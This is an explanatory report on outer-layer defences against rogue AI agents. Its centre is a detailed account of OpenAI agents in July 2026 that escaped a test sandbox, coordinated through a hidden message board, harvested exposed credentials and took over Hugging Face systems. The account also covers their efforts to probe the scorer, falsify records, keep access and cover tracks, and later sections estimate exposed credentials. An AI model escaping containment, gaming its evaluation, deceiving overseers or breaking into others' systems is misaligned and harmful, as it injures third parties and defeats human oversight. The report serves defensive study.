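# Leaked credentials, rate limits and abuse detection as an outer defence against rogue AI agents

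## What is the outer layer, and which agents is it meant to slow?

The outer layer is the set of routine defences that companies running websites and online services use against intruders, fraud and spam. An AI agent meets them only after it has left the control of its developer (the company that built it) or its operator (whoever runs it). The companies cancel leaked passwords and keys, cap the number of requests a customer may make, check who is signing up, and close accounts that break their rules. Engineers designed these measures for human offenders and simple automated programs. They matter to AI safety because an agent that escapes its developer's control, or one that a person sets to do harm, has to use the same services as everyone else.

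### Agents, and the defences they meet first

An AI model by itself only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when other software gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop, feeding the result of each step back in until it reaches some goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, adapt over many steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, included only products that could change things on a computer and choose their own tools, so a product that could only hold a conversation did not qualify. The ability to act in this way also makes agents a concern for other people's websites.

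A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its developer or operator allows. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a security practitioner's catalogue of what such an agent might do, reserves the term for agents whose goals also conflict with their makers' intent. A definition based on conduct is more useful for the outer layer, because a website can observe an agent's requests but not its goals.

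The outer layer begins after the developer's own defences, which an agent has to get past before it reaches anyone else's website. The developer first trains the model, rewarding it for staying within its task and refusing harmful requests. Monitoring software, often a second AI model, then reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts) and raises an alarm. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. Controls on the sandbox's outgoing traffic limit the agent to a short list of addresses or cut it off from the internet altogether.

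In security engineering, defence in depth means using several different defences so that one failure does not decide the outcome. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) compares these defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices may cover. They run from training through product safeguards to monitoring after release, and end with "societal resilience", society's capacity to resist harm, recover from it or adapt. The outer layer is a small and unusually concrete part of societal resilience.

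The picture holds only if the slices fail for different reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Developers also switch off some inner defences on purpose, to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations from which those agents escaped. The outer layer has an advantage here because other companies run it, on other software and for their own reasons, and a developer's mistake does not switch it off.

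### Who can switch the agent off?

How much falls to the outer layer depends on where the agent is running and on who has the power to end it.

If an agent escapes while its model is still running in its developer's data centre, its actions can reach outside systems, but the developer can still end it. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that the company knows where the data centre is and can shut the whole thing down if it must. In July, OpenAI took milder steps than a full shutdown. It ended the test runs, removed administrator accounts that the agents had created and locked away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

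However, a developer can shut an agent down only once somebody knows there is a problem. Under rules that OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, judged that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against a developer that was looking for them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. An agent can also go rogue without any such deployment, as the July agents did when they escaped from runs that OpenAI itself had started.

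Once somebody, or the agent itself, has copied the weights out and the agent is running on stolen or rented computers, the developer can no longer shut it down. A cloud company can still close the account, and the owner of a hijacked machine can wipe it, if they find out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as relatively straightforward while an AI stays in data centres and much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers, where finding it might be "effectively impossible". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if the agent can also copy itself, no single party can enforce a shutdown across all the machines involved.

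*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, points out that an agent could run outside its developer's systems more cheaply, and without stolen weights, by buying access to a model hosted by a commercial provider. Customers can currently do this under a pseudonym. The agent's loop and memory would run on a rented server, while the model ran on the provider's systems. The server's host and the model's provider could each shut the agent down, but neither would have an obvious reason to do so. The study predates the July intrusion by a few weeks and rests on 14 expert interviews, so its detection methods are proposals that nobody had yet tried on a real escape.

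When someone misuses an agent, the person who could most easily stop it doesn't want to. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can close the customer's account. If the person has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights are free for anyone to download, the developer can't shut it off. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and in August 2026 OpenAI warned that open models would soon match the abilities its own agents had shown in July. A website can hardly tell a misused agent from an escaped one, because their requests look alike. But the person behind a misused agent can supply a real name, a bank card and a face for the camera, so a check that stops an unaided agent may not stop a misused one.

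### What an agent needs outside

A rogue agent on the internet depends on other people's systems, whatever its purpose. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it needs computing hardware, a model with software to direct it, memory, connections to outside services, and money to pay for them. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* lists the methods an agent might use to get these resources, with countermeasures for each. Five needs matter for the outer layer.

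| Need | What it looks like in practice | Defence that meets it | A way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A working password or key to somebody's system | Revoking exposed credentials; narrow permissions; short lifetimes | Finding another exposed credential, or a software flaw |
| An identity | An account in some name | Sign-up checks, such as puzzles meant for humans and proof of identity | Using an existing person's account, or recruiting a helper |
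| Computing power | A rented server, a hijacked machine, or paid access to a hosted model | Customer checks and usage caps at cloud and AI companies | Spreading the work over several providers |
| Money | A payment card or cryptocurrency | Identity checks at banks and exchanges; fraud detection | Payment in cryptocurrency |
| A place to store and pass data | A file store, a code repository, a site for pasting text | Rate limits; abuse detection; account closure | Moving to another platform |

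Some of these defences are easy to get around. A single cloud company can easily adopt know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks already carry out, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among others or move it to another country. Limits on an agent's access to money can be similarly easy to avoid. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an agent able to acquire it can effectively acquire resources in general.

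The five needs vary by agent. An agent still running on its developer's computers already has computing power, which the developer pays for, and may never need money, so those two rows of the table don't apply to it. An agent on rented machines needs everything in the table, and keeps needing it because the bills come every month. A misused agent gets its money and identity from the person directing it.

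Access deserves the most attention because a single stolen credential can meet several of an agent's needs at once. It opens a system, lets the agent act under the rightful owner's identity, and often comes with storage. It also lets the agent bypass sign-up checks. OpenAI found that in July its agents kept files and further credentials in another person's account on an outside storage service. That person's credential had already been publicly exposed.

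### One key in a public repository

An invented example introduces the vocabulary of the outer layer. A programmer writes an app that keeps its users' photographs with a storage company. The app communicates with the company's computers through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. With every request it sends an API key, a long string of characters that proves it has permission. To save time, the programmer types the key into the app's code. Later she publishes the code in a public repository, an online folder that anyone can read.

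The key is a credential. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, describes credentials as "the passwords and digital keys" that let a program use an account or service. A credential is supposed to be harder to fake than a name. In one case from the same study, an agent gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match its owner's. But a credential works for anyone who presents it, so once strangers can read the programmer's key, it protects her photographs no better than a display name would. The key is now an exposed credential, and it is a live one as long as the storage company still accepts it. Security firms tend to call credentials "secrets". A token is a credential that a service issues to a program or a user, often for a limited time or purpose, though everyday usage doesn't strictly separate tokens from keys.

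A key's permission scope, the list of actions it allows, determines what a stranger can do with it. An intruder with a read-only key can copy the photographs, and one whose key also allows writing can store its own files there, under the programmer's name and on her bill. Giving each key only the permissions its job requires is called least privilege.

Suppose the repository's host runs secret scanning, an automated search of text and files for strings that look like credentials, and warns her. Deleting the line from the code does not help much, because the repository keeps old versions and somebody may already have copied the key. She needs to revoke the key, which means the storage company stops accepting it and every copy becomes useless at once. Her own app also stops working unless she first creates and installs a new key. Replacing a credential and revoking the old one is called rotation,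 and the work it involves is one reason exposed keys stay active.

If an agent finds the key before she acts, two more defences apply. A rate limit caps how many requests an account, key or address may make in a given time. At 100 requests a minute and one photograph per request, copying a million photographs takes about a week, or about 17 hours with ten keys that each have their own cap. Abuse detection is how a platform finds accounts or activity that break its rules. The storage company might notice that a key that normally sends a few requests an hour from one city is now running at the limit all night from a data centre abroad, and suspend the key.

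### Stopping, delaying and revealing

If the programmer revokes her key before the agent tries it, she blocks that route. A rate limit only delays the agent. An alert about odd traffic reveals it, and so does a decoy credential, a fake key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* recommends scattering these decoys widely. Most of the outer layer is what engineers call friction, meaning anything that makes an action slower, more expensive or more likely to be discovered without making it impossible.

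Revoking an API key blocks one means of access, but the agent keeps running and can try others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early puts everyone back where they started. The paper is about catastrophes, and its measures go as far as cutting electricity, but the distinction also applies to a single API key.

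Slowing an agent helps only if someone uses the extra time to act. If an agent on its developer's computers takes a week to copy photographs, the developer may notice in that time and end the run. But the same delay won't prevent the theft by an agent on a hijacked machine that no one is looking for.

Whether the outer layer reveals a rogue agent depends on who receives the alarm, and most of the people who operate the layer do not know they are containing one. The storage company sees a stolen key in use, but it cannot tell whether a teenager, a criminal gang or an AI agent is behind the requests, and its usual response does not require it to find out. OpenAI records that Hugging Face had begun replacing stolen credentials in July before either company knew whose agents had taken them. Hugging Face could respond without knowing this, which is a strength of defences that work on conduct alone,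 but it could not alert the one company able to switch the agents off. Bollinger and colleagues make the general point that the cloud and API providers who can see an agent's traces are not the people watching for AI risk. When the storage company suspends the leaked key, it will write to the programmer, but it has no reason to write to an AI developer and would not know which one to contact.

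## What did this layer do when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026?

In July 2026, Hugging Face faced a real version of the storage company's problem. Somebody was using stolen keys on its systems, and it did not know who. The intruders were the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. The outer layer did little to keep them out. Exposed credentials worked when the agents tried them, and one useful service required no credential. Some narrow permissions stopped individual requests. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion, ended it and announced it before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

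### Why the agents left their test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and at least some of those have no solution. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for them. Agents stuck on hopeless tasks began to probe the store. They found that they could leave notes for one another in it, and on July 8 they exploited a flaw to make it relay their requests to the internet.

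Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did for METR, with help from Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them used the improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

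Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they feared the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Either way, they were seeking information and were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the intrusion tested defences around access, identity and storage far more than those around money and computing power.

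The three investigators had unusual but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their brief excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the affair. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data missed a small fraction of the activity, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are best read as good estimates. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's technical report, so what is known about the credentials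 depends mainly on OpenAI's own account, and on Hugging Face's where the two overlap.

### Exposed credentials, from May to July

OpenAI's agents had been using other people's Hugging Face credentials since May. On May 13, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run could not find a protein database file it needed. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's token that was already public. On May 26 other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to write to the platform. In about an hour they had created a repository, put up a small program that relayed their web requests, and run a Google search through it. They then set up a second relay under a different user's account.

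Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that agents had also compromised two user accounts in May and mapped parts of Hugging Face's network, which OpenAI had not described. OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing these findings. Nobody has found direct evidence that the May activity led to the July attack. But if someone had told Hugging Face in May that strangers were using its customers' tokens, it would have had six weeks to look for other misused tokens.

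At 18:14 UTC on July 9, the agents found a login belonging to a customer of Organization 1, OpenAI's label for an unnamed company that stores software packages. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and reports that the login came from an archive of leaked posts from Pastebin, a text-sharing site. Forty-five minutes after finding the login, the agents were uploading files to the customer's account. They kept using the account for attack programs and stolen data until July 13.

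At 09:41 on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that they gave both read and write access, then posted them on the message board for the other agents.

The agents also needed a computer outside OpenAI to work from, and they got one without having to find a password. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online a copy of CyberGym, an older security benchmark that runs code submitted by its users. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer's service let "anyone on the internet" run code and that Modal's own platform remained secure (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agents took full control of the customer's workspace and used it as a base for the rest of the attack.

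The two companies give different times for when this happened. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents ran commands with full control from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates the first code they ran there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. The gap does not change the order of events, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on times given to the minute.

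### From one worker to administrator in under 13 hours

Hugging Face runs machines, called workers, that open the datasets its users upload and show other people the first rows. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a worker return some of the worker's private files along with the data. The first file came back at 04:38 and contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run the live service. Within 26 minutes the credentials were on the message board. At 16:07 an agent used another flaw to run its own commands on a worker.

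From then on the agents advanced mostly by collecting credentials. They took keys to the company's staff virtual private network (VPN), code repositories, messaging system, production databases and several cloud accounts. OpenAI also lists dozens of API keys for other companies' services. The VPN key let the agents get past the network restrictions that protected Hugging Face's source code, which engineers had set up as a separate defence.

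The most damaging credential belonged to a shared connector that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters, which are groups of machines run as a unit. Hugging Face had mistakenly given the connector's account the highest administrative rights. According to noze, the stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 on July 11. OpenAI says the agents used it around midnight and that the access it gave at that point was equivalent to an administrator's but read-only. Within hours, other agents were creating their own workloads in connected clusters. The advance from running code on one worker to administrative control across several clusters took under 13 hours, and by the end the agents had run code on 41 workers.

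The agents took less than their access allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets apparently connected with the two benchmarks. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Cross reports that Hugging Face still had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account published on July 27, describes how the agents moved through the company's systems. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. They used their own platform's logs and the agents' logs, which they had retrieved from the hijacked CyberGym workspace while fighting off the intrusion. An animated replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy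 of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the daily counts that noze reports.

| Day | Recovered actions | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, taking over the CyberGym workspace, setting up ways to pass commands |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for targets and credentials |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face's workers and clusters |
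| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and in code repositories |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying out source code, trying to keep access, covering tracks |

These are only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Some agents used other routes, including relays through Artifactory, so the true number is probably higher. More than a quarter of the recovered actions date from the first two days, before the agents had read anything from a production worker.

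Most of the actions achieved nothing. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security firm SecureLayer7, Hatagale counts only 56 that carried data out, about 0.3% of the total. A human intruder with that success rate would probably have given up, or at least slowed down, but the agents tried another route. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at such speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Defences that rely on an intruder losing patience are less effective against such agents, although each of the thousands of failures also gives a defender a chance to notice the intrusion.

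### Scanning and revocation

The agents found exposed credentials by searching public pages, where a defender could also have found them. Either secret scanning had not covered those pages, or nobody had revoked the credentials it found.

The 14 tokens were the easiest to catch. Hugging Face had issued them and hosted the dataset that contained them, so it could have found and cancelled them without another company's help. The login of Organization 1's customer was harder to catch because it was in an archive on someone else's website. Organization 1 would have had to search the wider internet for it or get a warning from someone who did.

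Revoking the 14 tokens in the roughly 19 hours between their discovery and the upload of the malicious dataset would probably have delayed the break-in but not prevented it. The agents needed an account with write permission to publish the dataset, so without a live token they would have had to find another or open their own account. They had found tokens easily in May, which suggests the delay might have lasted only hours, and the flaws in Hugging Face's workers would still have been there when they arrived. The Organization 1 login was also useful but probably replaceable, since the agents were using several other public services for storage.

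Revocation worked better once Hugging Face knew about the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. This was harder than cancelling a list of stolen tokens because the agents had also taken a signing key, the secret a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine. An intruder with a signing key can make new tokens that the service will accept, so cancelling them one by one does not help until the service replaces the key.

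On July 13, OpenAI's agents stole the signing key for Artifactory's administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a different OpenAI model found the stolen material in a part of the store that anyone inside could read, and they used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI had not replaced the key because it did not yet know about the theft.

### Permissions

Permissions blocked some of what the agents tried to do. One agent, running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained temporary credentials for the machine running a Hugging Face worker. OpenAI records that the agent could use them to read details of that machine and the worker's own workload, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Hatagale reports two further refusals from Hugging Face's timeline. A list of permitted web addresses blocked an early attempt to make a worker fetch internal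 cloud data, and the cloud provider's permission system denied every real change the agents tried to make through it. The second refusal is less impressive than it sounds because most of the potentially destructive requests were dry runs, in which the agents asked only whether they would be allowed to act.

The list of permitted addresses stopped the agents only briefly. It restricted only what a worker could fetch from elsewhere, and the agents got what they wanted by making the worker read its own files.

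Like the shared connector, a storage component had permissions that were much too broad. It could start new workloads anywhere in its cluster, and agents used that right to take control of the underlying machines. noze argues that ordinary errors like these turned the attack from a compromise into a serious incident, and the sequence of events supports that reading. The agents needed undiscovered flaws to get into the workers, but they gained control of several clusters through a credential that allowed too much.

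The broad credentials were more dangerous because hundreds of agents were sharing what they found. While one GPT-5.6 agent was getting refusals, another took a production credential from the message board and read protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models. When agents share credentials, the loosest permission any of them can reach matters more to a defender than the strictest one in the system.

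Hugging Face later verified that its published packages were clean. On July 13 an agent had used a stolen key to alter a private code repository and open a pull request (a proposed change), which triggered an automatic test of the code. OpenAI reports that the pull request was closed and that none of it entered a release, but does not say who closed it. The agent had permission to write to the repository, so tight limits on its access cannot explain why the published packages were unaffected.

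### Accounts and public services

Checks on new accounts were mostly irrelevant because the agents were using real customers' tokens. The agents did face one barrier in May, when they filed access requests for two benchmark datasets that required approval.

Abuse detection had a better chance, since the agents ran much of the operation in public. Their program on the compromised workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded its results there. The agents also used paste sites, file-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests. noze points out that these are reputable services with many honest users, so a filter that blocks websites with bad reputations would not block them. If one service had closed an account, the agents could have moved the traffic to another.

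The agents also disguised much of the material by compressing and scrambling it. A plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the key.

An outside security firm, HiddenLayer, noticed part of the traffic. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes how the firm's monitoring found two public repositories during the incident where the agents were leaving material for one another. HiddenLayer's software catalogued 547 items and retrieved 510 of them, including attack tools, command output and stolen files. Because the agents used public services, they did not have to run a server, but they also left evidence where an unrelated company could collect it. The catalogue helped to explain the attack afterwards. To interrupt the attack, HiddenLayer would have had to recognise from those files that an intrusion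 was in progress and warn the victim, all within the roughly two and a half days that the episode inside Hugging Face lasted.

### Alerts over a weekend

Hugging Face's security software produced warnings during the attack, but the response to them was too slow. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise, and says that a combination of several signals revealed the compromise.

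Two summaries of the company's technical account explain this differently. noze says that nobody connected the signals or raised their priority while the attack was running. Hatagale says that the software did connect them, but failed to mark the result as urgent and page the engineer on duty. If noze is right, Hugging Face needed better detection; if Hatagale is right, it mainly needed the system to alert someone. Hugging Face's list of repairs covers both problems, with the emphasis on paging. The worst of the intrusion fell on a weekend, and a serious signal should now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

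The last action that Hugging Face recovered came on Monday afternoon, about 46 hours after the first command on a worker and after its security team had cut the agents' network access. Cutting access ended the intrusion but only partly explains why the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on July 12, for reasons they could not establish, and the daily counts had already halved by then. If the agents had kept running at full strength, Hugging Face might have had a harder job on Monday.

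Hugging Face did more about its warnings than OpenAI had done about earlier ones. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired Artifactory, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its security tests on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again.

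### The victim found out first

By the time Hugging Face had expelled the intruders, it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose agents had produced them. Its engineers first tried to read the log with leading commercial AI models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

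Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Its engineers used the model to decode the disguised material and reconstruct the sequence of events in hours, when they would have expected the work to take days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't send the stolen credentials to another company.

The refusals show that two defences against misuse can conflict. A filter that blocks anyone who submits attack code protects the public from criminals using chatbots, but it also obstructs the people cleaning up after an attack. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a suitable model before an incident and have it ready on their own machines. It does not present the problem as an argument against such filters. Its advice is reasonable for an AI company with spare hardware, but a small firm that cannot run a large model would depend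 on its provider recognising it as a legitimate defender in the middle of an emergency.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It had identified the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, reported the matter to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their tokens. It did not know which model was responsible and suggested, reasonably but wrongly, that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one.

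OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, where agents working on ExploitGym were breaking into the company's research infrastructure. The agents read 956 secrets from a store of credentials that day. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. While examining the Organization 1 account, its staff came across Hugging Face credentials among the files, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced.

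Hugging Face had already rotated two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. The companies realized they were probably investigating the same agents only when they compared their findings. Hugging Face had held part of the evidence pointing to OpenAI, which OpenAI had found separately through an attack on itself.

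About a week had passed since Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI had kept running its models in the meantime. OpenAI has since installed monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21. By July 23 it had shut down the known workloads running that family of models, and on July 29 it found and stopped another version, which was little used.

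## How many working credentials lie exposed on the public internet?

In July, OpenAI's agents found a customer's login in an archive of leaked posts and 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. Exposed credentials like these are common. Later that month, a scan of public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, found more than half a million credentials that still worked. Other scans have found hundreds of thousands more in AI training data and packaged software. Nobody knows the total, because each scan covers only some places and some types of credential, and the same credential often turns up in several scans.

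### Detected, live and powerful

A scanner first finds strings that look like credentials. Some still work, but others are made-up examples, unrelated strings with the same format, or revoked credentials. To find the live ones, the scanner uses each string to make a harmless request to the company that would have issued it, which succeeds only if the credential is valid. For a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the scanner requests the identity of the account the key belongs to, and the key is live if AWS returns it.

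The answer does not show whether the key is powerful, meaning that its holder can change things or act as an administrator. Pagani and Ivanov (2026) warn in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* that these tests typically cannot confirm who owns a credential or everything it permits. Finding out takes further requests, which researchers are wary of making without the owner's consent. Figures on power therefore cover far fewer credentials than figures on validity.

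A search can detect far more possible keys than actually work. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the front pages of about 9.3 million web domains, recorded in September 2025, for keys to 14 services. They found about 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 worked. Most of the false alarms came from the search pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matches many of the random identifiers that websites use to track visits. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, whose pattern is also loose, leaves about 7,500 candidates, of which 21% worked. Many of the rest were genuine keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced.

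Testing also misses some working credentials. Demir and colleagues detected 557 types of credential but could confirm validity for only 14 services. A private key, which a server uses to prove its identity, has no issuer that can confirm it is valid. Pagani and Ivanov instead compared private keys from public software packages with the keys that servers across the internet were using. They found 583 matches on about 200,000 machines, although two keys built into known devices accounted for roughly 80,000 of those machines. Some credentials expire within minutes or hours, so a scan months later will count them as invalid even if an intruder could have used them on the day they leaked.

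### Where the live ones are

The largest count of live credentials comes from Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The firm, which makes the widely used scanner TruffleHog, searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories that others had assembled for training AI models, and tested the credentials it found on July 27 and 28, 2026. The snapshot closed in August 2025 and kept only the current version of each repository's main branch, so the count leaves out later uploads and anything that survives only in old versions.

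*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, written by Ayrey for the same firm, describes a 2026 search of 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets, which found 221,303 live, unique credentials in 6,003 datasets. Marshall's *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* covers two smaller code hosts, GitLab and Bitbucket. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) covers Gitee, a Chinese code host. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) includes a scan of Docker Hub, a public library of images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run.

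| Place | Searched | Live credentials | Live per 1,000 searched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 224 million repositories | 543,699 | 2.4 | Truffle Security, tested July 2026 |
| Hugging Face | About 815,000 datasets | 221,303 | About 270 | Ayrey, 2026 |
| Docker Hub | 15 million images | 101,186 | 6.7 | GitGuardian, 2025 |
| Gitee | 7.25 million repositories | 26,400 | 3.6 | The Hacker News, October 2026 |
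| GitLab | 5.6 million repositories | 17,430 | 3.1 | Marshall, 2025 |
| Bitbucket | 2.6 million repositories | 6,212 | 2.4 | Marshall, 2025 |
| Websites | 9.3 million domains | 1,748 | 0.2 | Demir and colleagues, pages from September 2025 |

The four code hosts have similar rates, between two and four live credentials per thousand repositories, even though the methods differed. Hugging Face's rate is much higher because a single dataset may hold copies of millions of web pages, code files or chat logs. This copying also spreads credentials across datasets. Ayrey found 44% of the live credentials in more than one dataset, and one key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation appeared in 1,131 datasets.

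Adding up the rows would probably count some credentials twice. More than 51,000 of the live credentials on Hugging Face appear in The Stack, a collection of public code, or in copies of it, so some of them are probably in the GitHub count too.

Marshall scanned all of GitLab's public repositories in about 24 hours for roughly $770, or about four cents per live credential found. A rogue agent with that much money could run the same scan.

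The Docker Hub figure is the least certain. GitGuardian confirmed that about 101,000 of the 1.18 million credentials it detected there were live, including more than 7,000 AWS keys. Pagani and Ivanov scanned Docker Hub in 2026 and confirmed 199 of 98,816, including five AWS keys. They chose about 90,000 accounts, favouring popular projects, large companies and organisations that invite reports of security flaws, which probably look after their credentials better than most. More than half of their candidate credentials came from seven files of application data. The two results can both be right, but neither gives a reliable rate for Docker Hub as a whole. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) reports a third scan, which found 10,456 images with at least one exposed key among those uploaded in November 2025.

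### The 28.65 million figure

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports a much larger number. The firm monitors public commits on GitHub (sets of changes that programmers save to a repository) and detected 28.65 million new credentials in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

This figure is mainly a count of detections. For types of credential that produce many false alarms, GitGuardian counts a credential only if it was valid when it first appeared, but for other types it relies on pattern matching. About 45% of the total are "generic" credentials, such as passwords and custom tokens, which have no recognisable issuer to check with. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many keys an agent could use today.

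The 34% rise also depends on revised data. GitGuardian originally counted 23.77 million credentials for 2024, the number that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes. GitGuardian then improved its filter for false alarms, reprocessed its data back to 2021 and lowered the 2024 figure to about 21 million. Applying the same filter to all those years is the right way to compare them, but outsiders have to trust the filter. GitHub reported 39 million leaks for 2024, almost twice the revised figure, so these totals depend heavily on who is counting and how.

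The growth in the total number of exposed credentials is easier to explain by the growth in public code than by programmers becoming more careless. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, faster than detected credentials, so the number of credentials per commit fell by about 6%. Truffle Security reports the opposite trend, from 3.7 live credentials per million files last changed in 2014 to 11.6 per million in 2025. However, it counted only credentials that still worked in July 2026, and owners have had eleven more years to revoke the older ones, which explains at least part of the rise.

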